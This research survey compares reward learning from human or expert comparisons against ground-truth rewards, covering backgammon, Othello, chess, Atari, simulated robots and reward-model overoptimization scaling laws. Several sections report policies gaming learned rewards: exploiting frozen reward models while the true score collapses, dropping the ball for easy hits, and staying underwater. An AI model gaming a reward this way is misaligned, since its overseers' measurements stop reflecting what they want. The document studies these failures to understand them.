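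Those endgame experiments also showed a problem with learning from results. As training went on, the network's estimates grew more accurate, but its choice of moves usually peaked after several tens of thousands of games and then got worse. Tesauro suggests that the positions that arise in self-play may differ from the test positions, or that the network may improve its estimates in ways that don't help it rank moves. In the second case, the network is optimizing a proxy even though every result it learns from is correct.

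The two methods also received different amounts of information. Tesauro estimates that a game's result supplies one bit, or two if it includes whether the winner scored a "gammon", a win that counts double. The 200,000 games therefore supplied 200,000 to 400,000 bits. A choice among 20 moves supplies at most 4.3 bits, so 15,000 choices supply at most about 65,000. More self-play games would have required only computer time, while each further comparison needed an expert. His test can't show how much of the gap would have remained with, say, ten times as many expert choices.

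Another cause is that the comparison-trained networks learned the expert's patient, blocking style but couldn't properly evaluate the complicated positions it often led to, in which both sides had long blockades. A human expert who steers for such a position knows how to play it. The self-play networks developed a style of running and tactical fighting, and because they learned from their own games, they had trained on the kinds of position that style produced.

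### Where the experts were wrong

The self-play programs also found moves that experts had rejected for decades. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes two of them.

In the 30 years before TD-Gammon, nearly all backgammon experts played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by using the 1 to move a checker from their 6 point to their 5 point. This "slotting" play leaves a lone checker that the opponent will probably hit, but if the opponent misses, the player can quickly build a strong position. TD-Gammon instead "split" its two rearmost checkers by moving one from the 24 point to the 23 point. In 1992 the former world champion Bill Robertie published an analysis by TD-Gammon in which splitting did better. A few top players tried it and won tournaments, and within a few years slotting had almost vanished from tournament play.

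The other example comes from the final of the 1988 World Cup of Backgammon. Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled 4-4, which gave him four moves of four points each. He used two to hit a blot and secure the point it stood on, and two to bring a pair of checkers from his 11 point to his 7 point to block the opponent. Three world-class commentators approved of his play. TD-Gammon made the same hit but used the other two moves to advance a pair of rear checkers from the 21 point to the 17 point. Experts would have dismissed this play because they considered the 21 point a better defensive post than the 17 point, and the 7 point a better block than the 11 point. TD-Gammon estimated that its play was better by nearly a tenth of a point per game, a substantial margin for a single move.

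Both verdicts rest on rollouts, in which a program plays out each candidate position thousands of times with different dice and compares the average results. TD-Gammon ran these rollouts itself, so weaknesses in its play could have affected the results. Tesauro notes that experts had come to trust rollouts even from mediocre programs in fairly normal positions. The tournament results also give some independent support for the opening verdict, but there is no such check for the 4-4 play.

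These cases matter for preference training because the experts agreed with each other. A reward model trained on expert backgammon openings from the 1980s would have learned to favor slotting, and comparisons from more experts would have strengthened that preference. Checking whether raters agree would not have exposed the error.

Learning from game results also left TD-Gammon with weaknesses. Kit Woolsey, a leading backgammon analyst, studied dozens of its games and concluded that its judgment in unclear positions was far better than his. He found it less reliable in technical positions that a person can work out by calculation. In 1991, the first version lost 13 points over 51 games against three top players. A later version, which also searched a little way ahead, lost to Robertie by one point over 40 games.

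### Othello, where expert moves won

Runarsson and Lucas got the opposite result in *Preference Learning for Move Prediction and Evaluation Function Approximation in Othello* (2014). Othello players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip the opponent's trapped discs to their own colour. Whoever has more discs at the end wins. Corners are very valuable because a disc there can't be flipped. The squares next to a corner are dangerous because a disc there may let the opponent take the corner.

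Runarsson and Lucas trained several programs on the same 1,000 games from the French Othello league and kept another 1,000 for testing. Every program added up weights for the features of a position and looked one move ahead. The small version had 192 weights, one for each state (empty, black or white) of each of the 64 squares. The large version had 6,561 weights for patterns of four to six squares.

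The comparison learner looked for weights w that satisfied

w · (x_chosen − x_rejected) ≥ 1

as nearly as possible, where x_chosen describes the board after the expert's move and x_rejected describes the board after a move the expert could have made instead. The outcome learner used a form of temporal-difference learning that solves for the weights directly and needs no learning rate. It received 1 when Black won, −1 when White won and 0 for a draw.

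With the large set of features, the best comparison learner predicted 53% of the experts' moves in the test games, far more than the outcome learner. Its accuracy fell to about 40% in the middle of the game, when players have more moves to choose from. With the small set, the outcome learner was slightly more accurate than the comparison learner in the final stages of the game and much less accurate before that.

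The weights for the corners suggest why. Both methods learned that corners are valuable, but only the comparison learner reliably learned that the squares next to them are dangerous. When a player mistakenly plays on one of those squares, the opponent takes the corner and often flips the disc. The disc then has the winner's colour at the end of the game, so the final board doesn't show that playing it was a blunder. The outcome learner has to trace the loss back through all the moves in between. The comparison learner can detect the danger more directly, because each time an expert could have played next to a corner but chose another move, that choice counts against the square.

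Predicting expert moves well doesn't guarantee winning, so Runarsson and Lucas also held a league of 17 programs, ten of their own and seven from earlier work. Each pair played 2,000 games from 1,000 openings. The best program trained on comparisons beat every other program head to head. Against its strongest rival, which was trained with a mix of temporal-difference learning and simulated evolution, it won 1,134.5 points to 865.5, or 57% of the total.

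The rival did better against weak programs. Runarsson and Lucas suggest that it had learned to exploit the frequent bad play it encountered while evolving, whereas the comparison learner had trained only on games between strong players. The comparison-trained backgammon networks also had trouble with unfamiliar positions.

The outcome learner's defeat is weak evidence about TD-Gammon's method, because TD-Gammon learned from games it played itself. If it overrated a type of position, it steered into such positions, lost and corrected the estimate. The Othello outcome learner was trained on a fixed set of games between people and played none during training, so it got no feedback on its own mistakes. The 1,000 games also gave it only 1,000 results to learn from, while they yielded about 438,000 comparisons between a chosen move and a rejected one. Many of those comparisons overlap, but each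 concerns a particular move, whereas a result covers a whole game.

Another program in the league allows a fairer test because it had the same features as the comparison learner. Its designer used simulated evolution to find a good set of patterns and temporal-difference learning to set their weights, with 30,000 training games in each of 150 generations and no human games. Runarsson and Lucas then borrowed the patterns for their own large programs, including the comparison learner. The evolved program chose very different moves from the experts and played strongly, but the comparison learner, trained on 1,000 expert games, still beat it.

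Dice may explain part of the difference between Othello and backgammon. Tesauro had argued that dice help self-play by forcing a program into a wide variety of positions. Without them, a program that plays itself may keep to a narrow set of positions and settle on a bad strategy that happens to work against itself. Researchers had already seen this in checkers and Go. Tesauro also expected the value of a position to change more abruptly in games without chance, which makes it harder to learn. Nobody has tested how much either effect contributed in Othello.

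The Othello result also applies only to fairly small programs that look one move ahead. Logistello, which Runarsson and Lucas call the strongest Othello program, learned from game results and had so many of them that it did not need expert choices. It has about 1.5 million pattern features. Its training data came from some 80,000 games between an earlier version of itself and another program, and exact search supplied the correct values of positions near the end of the game.

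The method of learning from comparisons also made a large difference. Runarsson and Lucas fitted a Bradley–Terry model, the formula behind most reward models, to the same expert moves. It predicted slightly more moves than their own comparison learner with the small set of features but far fewer with the large set, mostly because their version could handle only features that are either present or absent. Another program, which learned to sort positions into chosen and rejected ones without pairing them, predicted about as many expert moves as the Bradley–Terry program but played noticeably worse. Two programs can therefore agree with experts equally often and still differ in strength, since a few terrible moves are enough to lose a game.

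### What chess annotators leave out

Chess provides more detailed expert judgments. Strong players publish games annotated with standard symbols that rate moves from "very poor" to "very good" and positions from a decisive advantage for White to a decisive advantage for Black. Christian Wirth and Johannes Fürnkranz turned these symbols into comparisons, then used the comparisons to set the weights of the 16 features in the evaluation function of Cuckoo, a strong open-source chess program.

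An early study, *First Steps Towards Learning from Game Annotations* by Wirth and Fürnkranz, used only the ratings of moves, which gave about 190,000 comparisons. The program generally played better when trained on more of them. Its final rating was well above that of a version with random weights (2332 Elo) and well below that of the original Cuckoo (2966 Elo).

The original program's hand-set weights agreed with the annotators on 66.2% of the comparisons, slightly more than the 65.1% that the weights learned from annotations reached on comparisons held back from training. The difference in playing strength was much larger than one would expect from a gap of about one percentage point. More flexible models reached almost 69% agreement, but Wirth and Fürnkranz couldn't easily test their play in the chess program.

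Wirth and Fürnkranz (2014), in *Preference Learning from Annotated Game Databases*, added the ratings of positions. If an annotator gave White a moderate advantage at one point in a game and called the chances equal at another, the first position counted as better for White. They compared positions only within a game, because one annotator may call an advantage decisive when another would call it moderate. They obtained 5.05 million position comparisons from 86,767 annotated games.

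Programs trained on comparisons of positions played much better than programs trained on comparisons of moves, although they also had about 27 times as many comparisons. A program trained on a tenth of the position comparisons, about 500,000, was almost as strong as one trained on all 5.05 million. Adding the move comparisons didn't help.

The learned programs underestimated material, the value of the pieces on the board. Wirth and Fürnkranz attribute this to annotators' tendency to comment on interesting positions, where the assessment isn't obvious. A player who has lost a queen for nothing is clearly in trouble, so such positions rarely get a symbol, and a program that learns only from symbols has little chance to discover how much a queen is worth. During a search, though, the program constantly comes across such positions.

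To test this explanation, they created extra comparisons in which one side had a very clear material advantage. These improved the programs' play, whereas adding more of the original comparisons had not. The problem was the choice of positions, and the annotators' judgments of them may have been sound. The same problem could arise whenever people compare only the cases they find worth discussing.

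Even so, the learned evaluation functions were not quite as strong as Cuckoo's original one. Cuckoo's original weights were tuned by hand, so this shortfall does not measure the gap between preference training and ground-truth training. Measuring that gap would require training the same 16 weights on game results and playing the two versions against each other, which neither study did.

Comparisons can also come from game results instead of human judgment. DeepChess, a 2016 program, learned to pick the better of two chess positions by training on pairs, with one position from a game White won and the other from a game White lost. Some of these labels are wrong, since players sometimes lose from winning positions, but the errors don't come from anyone's taste or from an annotator's choice of what to discuss. DeepChess therefore learned from results, as TD-Gammon did, even though its training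 data has the same form as a rater's choices.

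## Learned rewards and true scores in video games and simulated robots

Most comparisons in the board-game studies came from experts' recorded moves. In video games and simulated robotics, raters can compare short clips of the policy's own behaviour while it trains. The game score or the simulator's reward provides the ground truth. Policies trained on these comparisons nearly matched policies trained on the true reward in simple robot tasks, but fell short in many Atari games. They sometimes did better than policies trained on the true score in games where a beginner rarely scores.

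### Training on clips

Christiano and colleagues trained the policy and the reward model at the same time. While the policy played, a rater compared pairs of clips from its play and could also declare a tie or answer "can't tell". The researchers trained the reward model on these answers and the policy on the reward model's updated scores. They also trained a second policy with the same algorithm on the true reward, and scored both policies by the true reward.

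Christiano and colleagues blacked out the score on the Atari screen so that the preference-trained policy could not get the true reward from it. They also hid the ends of lives and games, because a policy can learn what to avoid if the game stops after a failure.

Contractors made most of the human comparisons. Before starting, they read a short description of the task and, for Atari, played the game for five minutes. Each comparison took three to five seconds, and a run needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of their time. In other runs, an error-free simulated rater made the comparisons instead.

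### Eight robot tasks and seven Atari games

Christiano and colleagues tested eight simulated robot tasks, including running, hopping, swimming and balancing a pendulum, with 350, 700 and 1,400 simulated comparisons. With 700, policies trained on the learned reward did nearly as well on all eight tasks as policies trained on the true reward, though training was less stable. With 1,400, they did slightly better. The researchers suggest this is because the learned reward is also high for behaviour that usually leads to high reward, which gives the policy more to learn from.

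Human raters made 700 comparisons per task. These worked as well as simulated comparisons on some tasks but only about half as efficiently on others. On Ant, a four-legged robot, people did significantly better than the simulated rater, apparently because their instructions told them to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful. The advantage therefore seems to have come as much from the instructions as from the raters' judgment.

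Christiano and colleagues also removed a penalty for large joint forces from the true reward, because raters can't see forces in a video. The gap might have been larger if they had kept it.

Atari was harder. Human raters made 5,500 comparisons per game. (The paper repeats the figures of 350 to 1,400 simulated comparisons for Atari, but its results there refer to 3,300 and more.) The simulated rater's policies compared with the true-score policies as follows:

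| Game | Result with simulated comparisons |
|---|---|
| Beamrider, Pong | Matched or came close with 3,300 comparisons |
| Seaquest, Q*bert | Came close eventually, but learned more slowly |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | Improved a lot but never caught up |
| Enduro | Struggled, as did the true-score policy |

On most games, human comparisons worked about as well as simulated ones or slightly worse. Their results were often similar to those from 40% fewer simulated comparisons. On Q*bert, the policy trained on human comparisons never cleared the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. Each human result comes from a single run, while the other results are averages of three runs on Atari and five on the robots.

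### When human raters beat the score

In the racing game Enduro, the player has to pass other cars. A policy that presses buttons at random rarely does, so it can learn almost nothing from the true score. Simulated ratings have the same problem, because two clips with no points count as a tie. Human raters rewarded any progress towards passing a car, which is known as reward shaping, and the policy trained on their ratings beat the one trained on the true score.

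This win depends on the learning algorithm. Christiano and colleagues used A3C, and they note that another algorithm, DQN, does about as well on the true score as their human-trained policy did. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) reports a score of about 1,600 on Enduro for a version of DQN trained with simulated comparisons, where A3C with simulated comparisons had scored 0. The human raters made up for A3C's poor exploration, but a different algorithm could also have fixed it.

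A similar caution applies to a later result in which training on comparisons beat training on the true reward. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) trained policies on fixed sets of recorded robot behaviour, with 100 to 500 real human comparisons per task. Its method fits the policy directly to the comparisons. On tasks where a robotic hand handles a pen, this method averaged 75.7, while two standard algorithms, CQL and IQL, averaged 43.3 and 52.6 with the true reward.

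However, An and colleagues also ran CQL and IQL on a reward learned from the comparisons, which holds the algorithm fixed:

| Tasks | Algorithm | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running, walking and hopping | CQL | 85.1 | 62.2 |
| Running, walking and hopping | IQL | 82.7 | 67.8 |
| Handling a pen | CQL | 43.3 | 25.0 |
| Handling a pen | IQL | 52.6 | 48.0 |
| Kitchen chores | CQL | 11.8 | 13.2 |
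| Kitchen chores | IQL | 54.7 | 44.1 |

Training on the true reward gave better results in five of the six rows, including both rows for the pen. An and colleagues suspect that CQL and IQL perform poorly with the hand's 24 degrees of freedom. If so, their own method did better because it avoids that weakness, and the preference comparisons may have been no better a training signal than the true reward.

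### Nine Atari games with an expert's help

Some games are too hard to explore from scratch, so Ibarz and colleagues first had the policy imitate recordings of an expert player. The policy then trained on a reward learned from 6,800 simulated comparisons and 1,000 automatic comparisons, each of which ranked an expert clip above one of the policy's early clips. The table compares its scores with those of the same algorithm trained with recordings and the true score. The ratios are calculated from the scores, except for Pong, where scores can be negative.

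| Game | Learned reward | True score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 | 1.22 |
| Pong | 19 | 11 | – |
| Beamrider | 4,100 | 5,170 | 0.79 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 | 0.65 |
| Q*bert | 14,000 | 21,800 | 0.64 |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 | 0.62 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 | 0.33 |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 | 0.27 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 | 0.04 |

Ibarz and colleagues warn that the two policies are not directly comparable because they received different amounts of feedback. The 6,800 comparisons, each between two 25-step clips, cover at most 340,000 of the preference-trained policy's 50 million steps, or less than 1%. The policy trained on the true score received it at every step. Ibarz and colleagues expect that this policy would do very poorly if it received the score on only 1% of its steps, but they give no figures.

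The table therefore measures how much performance is lost when a few thousand comparisons replace constant feedback. It can't show how much of that loss comes from using comparisons instead of scores. The earlier test by Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model on either choices between clips or the clips' true rewards, and neither was consistently better on Atari.

In Seaquest, though, the missing information about magnitude does seem to matter. The player controls a submarine that shoots enemies, picks up divers and must surface before its air runs out. Bringing a full load of divers to the surface earns far more than shooting enemies, but a single comparison can't show how much more. To learn the size of the difference, the reward model needs other comparisons that link the small reward to the large one.

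The policy never learned to surface. Ibarz and colleagues also attribute this to their decision to hide the ends of games, so that part of the gap did not come from the use of comparisons. They replaced the end of a game with a small penalty, and the policy could more than make up for it by staying underwater and shooting.

The expert recordings also affected the results. On Private Eye, comparisons of the policy's own clips seriously hurt performance, and the learned reward came out ahead only with the automatic labels. On Breakout, those labels hurt performance because the expert never used the best strategy, tunneling through the wall of bricks and bouncing the ball behind it.

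### Exploiting a frozen reward model

Ibarz and colleagues also took the reward model from a successful run on each game, stopped updating it and trained a new policy on it from scratch. The new policy did not do significantly better than the original in any game, although a finished reward model should make the task easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse. The new policy found behaviour that the reward model overrated, so the predicted reward kept rising while the game score collapsed. This overoptimization happened even though the simulated rater had made no mistakes.

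Part of the cause is that the learned reward can be mistimed. Each comparison covers whole 1.7-second clips, so the reward model can predict it correctly while assigning the reward to the wrong moment. The learned rewards matched the true score better over 1,000 steps than over 25. In some games, a policy can exploit mistimed rewards by repeating the moment that earns them without scoring points.

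When raters kept comparing clips throughout training, Ibarz and colleagues saw only temporary drops in score. Once a policy exploits a loophole often enough, clips of it reach the rater, who marks them down, and those comparisons correct the reward model. Christiano and colleagues' endless Pong rallies arose without this correction, because all the comparisons came from the start of training.

### What raters' errors cost

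Lee and colleagues tested their flawed simulated raters on two walking tasks, Walker and Quadruped, and two robot-arm tasks, Button Press and Sweep Into. They reported a normalized score, which is the preference-trained policy's score divided by the score of the policy trained on the true reward.

The short-sighted rater multiplies a step's reward by 0.9 for every step that follows it in the clip, so the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry about 65% of the weight. The noisy rater follows the Bradley–Terry formula, the mistaken rater flips 10% of its answers, and the indifferent rater declares a tie when two clips have similar rewards.

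Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) published detailed figures for these raters in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*. The figures below are averages over ten runs of PEBBLE, a widely used preference-training method. Metcalf and colleagues averaged the ratio over all of training, so slow learning lowers it even if the policy eventually catches up.

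| Task | Comparisons | No errors | Indifferent | Short-sighted | Noisy | Mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 250 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Walker | 500 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Walker | 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Quadruped | 250 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Quadruped | 2,000 | 0.94 | 1.10 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Button Press | 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
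| Button Press | 20,000 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Sweep Into | 2,500 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.22 |

The mistaken rater did worst in every row. On Walker, 1,000 comparisons with mistakes worked about as well as 500 without, but on Quadruped, 2,000 with mistakes worked only about as well as 250 without. The indifferent rater did at least as well as the error-free one throughout, which fits Zhao and colleagues' advice to let raters declare ties. Results varied a lot between runs, especially on Sweep Into, so small differences in the table are not reliable.

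The design of the reward model can matter as much as the raters. When Metcalf and colleagues also trained the reward model to predict the results of the robot's actions, the ratio on Quadruped with 500 error-free comparisons rose from 0.56 to 1.10. A ratio above 1 means the preference-trained policy was ahead on average over training, perhaps only because it learned faster.

More frequent mistakes can badly hurt training even with a method built to resist them. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) filters out comparisons that clash strongly with the reward model's predictions and reverses the most suspicious ones. With 10,000 comparisons on Button Press, its policy succeeded 99.9% of the time when 10% of the answers were wrong, 92.2% at 20% and 38.8% at 30%. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the success rate at 30% wrong answers to 80.0%.

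### Real people and simulated raters

Researchers still rely on these simulated errors. For example, *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) alters 16% or 28% of a simulated rater's answers. But real people differ from simulated raters in ways that an error rate doesn't capture.

Cheng and colleagues asked five students with no background in robotics to help teach a simulated robot to do backflips. The students disagreed with an expert's hand-written reward in nearly 40% of comparisons, yet 100 of their comparisons were enough for the robot to learn to do several backflips in a row. Random errors at that rate would have left very little to learn from, so the students were probably applying a fairly consistent standard that differed somewhat from the expert's.

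Training can also suffer when raters judge by a standard other than the game score. Ibarz and colleagues found that their human raters made mistakes in 5–10% of comparisons, but simulating mistakes at that rate had little effect on most games. Training with human raters still gave clearly worse results than training with the simulated rater on Pong, Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge. In Pong and Breakout, the human raters cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the policy sometimes gained by dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalized deaths, which the game score does not, and the policy became passive. Random mistakes also substantially reduced performance in that game.

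Like the Enduro raters, these raters were trying to help. Progress towards passing a car usually leads to passing it, but a policy can keep hitting the ball without ever scoring. Ibarz and colleagues also saw raters favour clips in which the policy seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. Their preference trapped the policy in repetitive behaviour instead of encouraging it to explore further.

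Recent studies on robot tasks mostly find small average differences between policies trained with human raters and those trained with simulated raters. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies averaged 78.6 over seven datasets with simulated raters and 75.5 with people. Most of the difference came from one walking dataset, where the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8. Two of the seven tasks have identical simulated-rater results, which may be a copying error. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) also found a small gap when eight people rated clips individually, even though they often gave different ratings to clips with similar true rewards.

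Most simulated raters judge a clip by its total reward, but people may also judge by something else. A clip that starts close to the goal can have a high total reward despite poor decisions. A rater might instead consider regret, meaning how far the decisions fell short of the best available ones. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) taught some raters to judge by regret. A reward model that assumed raters judged this way led to near-optimal behaviour more often with these raters than with untaught ones. Teaching raters to judge by total reward gave comparatively poor results.

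Human errors may also depend on what a clip shows. According to *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such errors can be harder to detect than errors spread evenly over all comparisons. If raters always misjudge the same kind of movement, their answers look consistent, so a filter built for random mistakes may keep them.

Sometimes the disagreement may come from a flaw in the true reward. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), most raters preferred the lower-scoring clip in some pairs because the higher-scoring movement looked clumsy, even though they could see both scores. *VLP* (2025) replaced a simulated rater with an AI model that judges clips against a description of the task, and the resulting policies did as well or better. *VLP* suggests that the hand-written rewards for some tasks, including Button Press, may not describe the task accurately.

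Close agreement with the true reward does not guarantee a good result either. In *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), a robot arm combines many possible movements, giving more weight to those the reward model scores highly. One author compared 300 pairs of clips of the arm opening a drawer, and matched the true ranking in 97.6% of the pairs where they chose a winner. With nearly equal weights, the arm opened the drawer in all 20 runs. When the weights strongly favoured the top-scoring movements, it failed in all 20, because it pulled about 10 cm short of the handle. With a reward model trained on 500 simulated comparisons, it failed in 9 of 20. On a second task, sliding a plate, human comparisons led to a true reward of 1,066, against 499 for simulated comparisons of the same pairs.

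## Overoptimization curves measured against correct answers

An overoptimization curve plots the true score against the amount of optimization, showing when further optimization begins to lower that score, as it did with the frozen reward models in Atari. The best-known curves come from experiments that used a second reward model's scores as the true score. When researchers count correct answers instead, some curves also rise and then fall, while others flatten or keep rising.

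### The original scaling laws

Measuring such a curve with human raters would take very many comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers to written instructions, they marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. Then they optimized a language model against each small reward model and tracked the gold score.

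The gold score rose, peaked and fell, while the small model's own score kept climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a starting score of 0, the gold score followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β·log d)

Here α sets how fast the score climbs at first, and β sets how fast the reward model's flaws offset those gains. Both are fitted, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient.

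For best-of-n, the KL divergence follows directly from the number of samples:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, a KL of about 6. It then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 samples, a KL of about 10, which is much better evidence than a good fit to the data used to choose it. The formula for reinforcement learning is less well supported because it can't hold near a KL of zero, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted worse.

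### Where the peaks lie

At the peak, the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, and for reinforcement learning it is α − β·log d − β. Solving for d gives

| | Distance d at the peak | Gold score at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | α / (2β) | α² / (4β) |
| Reinforcement learning | exp(α/β − 1) | β · exp(α/β − 1) |

With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5, a KL of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 samples to reach.

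| Samples | KL | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 1.15 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The curve is very flat near the top because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. With 64 samples, the policy gets 92% of the largest possible gain, and with 60,000 it still gets 93%. The gain would disappear only at d = 5, which takes about 200 billion samples. An experiment that stops at a few hundred samples can therefore miss the decline.

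The peak's position is very sensitive to the coefficients. If β rises from 0.2 to 0.25, the best-of-n peak moves from about 1,400 samples to about 150, and the reinforcement learning peak moves from d = 54.6 to d = 20.1.

These distances don't show which method is better, since each method has its own coefficients. Reinforcement learning also uses much more KL divergence to achieve the same effect, roughly ten times as much according to Lambert in *Lecture 9* of his RLHF course. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the small reward model's score instead, the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

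### Why the gold score falls

Random noise in the reward model can't explain the fall. Suppose the learned reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Each extra point of learned reward then brings, on average,

Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(noise))

points of true reward. If the noise has a third of the variance of the true reward, that comes to 0.75 points. The true gain is smaller than it looks, but it never reverses.

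Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the comparisons. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to reward length even where it no longer helps. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An overoptimized policy scores well on new prompts too, but the score no longer measures what people want.

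Larger reward models had a smaller β, so overoptimization set in more slowly. In reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted reward models of every size, and only β changed. A larger policy started from a higher score and gained less from optimization, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty made training stop earlier on the same curve without raising the gold score at any given KL divergence, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

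More comparisons also helped, but less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Four passes through the same comparisons gave 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

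### How much the comparisons can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply the missing rule for the amount of data. They model the true scores of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Whatever the training method, the average gain over the starting policy is then at most

s · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

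where K is the KL divergence the policy may use, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The formula combines two limits. First, a policy that stays within a KL divergence of K can't gain more than s·√(2K), even with access to every true score. Second, M comparisons cover at most 2M answers and give no information about the rest, so the policy can do no better than the best relevant answer among those compared. The best of many normal draws improves very slowly as their number grows. If every answer were relevant to every prompt, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million would raise the second limit only from 3.9 to 5.4 standard deviations.

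Best-of-n has a KL divergence of about log n − 1, so the two limits meet when n is roughly proportional to the number of relevant comparisons. Drawing more samples than that can't raise the limit. The formula describes the best achievable result rather than the result of using a particular flawed reward model, so it doesn't predict a decline.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained smaller ones on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They drew up to 8,192 answers per prompt and recorded the highest gold score along each best-of-n curve. For the smallest reward model, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, too close to distinguish from √(log M), but √(log M) fit better in the tests with larger reward models and error-free labels.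 The pattern also held when noise reversed a third of the labels, though the fit was slightly weaker.

Each prompt in this experiment had 300 comparisons, so larger datasets covered more prompts. The smallest covered two. The results therefore show the benefit of covering more prompts, and collecting more comparisons on the same prompts might produce a different curve.

### Retraining the reward model between rounds

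In Atari, comparing the policy's new behaviour throughout training kept such falls temporary. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies for reinforcement learning in k rounds, each with a fresh reward model and an equal share of the total distance d:

R(d) = d · (α − β·log d + β·log k)

The peak of this curve is k times as high as the peak for a single round, so each round would add the same amount. This assumes α and β stay constant across rounds and the distances add up.

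Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with small language models and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200 and became negative. When each round restarted from the original policy, the gold score stayed positive by the fourth round, even at high KL divergences. The learned and gold scores moved closer together with each round. But the improvements shrank after the third round, and some overoptimization remained with every design tested.

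Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, partly because the reward model had more data. Training only on the latest round's comparisons kept the amount of data constant and still gave much better results than the first round, so the fresh comparisons also helped.

Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable approach. Continuing from the previous round's policy, the arrangement closest to the one in Gao and colleagues' formula, did worst. Policies trained this way often failed to recover once they had overoptimized, and their average gold score in the third and fourth rounds never rose above zero. By then their answers had lost much of their variety, which left few distinct answers for training to learn from.

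### When the gold model is wrong

All of these curves rely on a learned gold reward model. The small models learn from its labels, so they may also learn its mistakes, and an answer that exploits a shared mistake counts as an improvement. The gold score could then keep rising after the answers start to get worse.

In one example from Gao and colleagues, the prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 samples, the small reward model picked "A sponge", the correct answer, which had a gold score of 0.48. From 30,000 samples, it picked an answer about a pothole letting water into the road, which had a gold score of 0.55. The gold score rose even though the second answer was wrong.

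### Counting correct answers

Researchers can check whether the selected answer to a mathematics problem is right. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) reported an overoptimization curve measured this way a year before the scaling laws were published. On GSM8K, the set of grade-school problems the paper introduced, best-of-n accuracy rose up to 400 samples (a KL divergence of about 5) and then fell, probably because the extra samples included wrong solutions that the scoring model rated highly. Choosing the answer by a vote among several top-scoring solutions raised accuracy further.

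The 6-billion-parameter scoring model learned from solutions labelled right or wrong according to their final answers, not from comparisons. A learned score can therefore be overoptimized even when it was trained without preference data.

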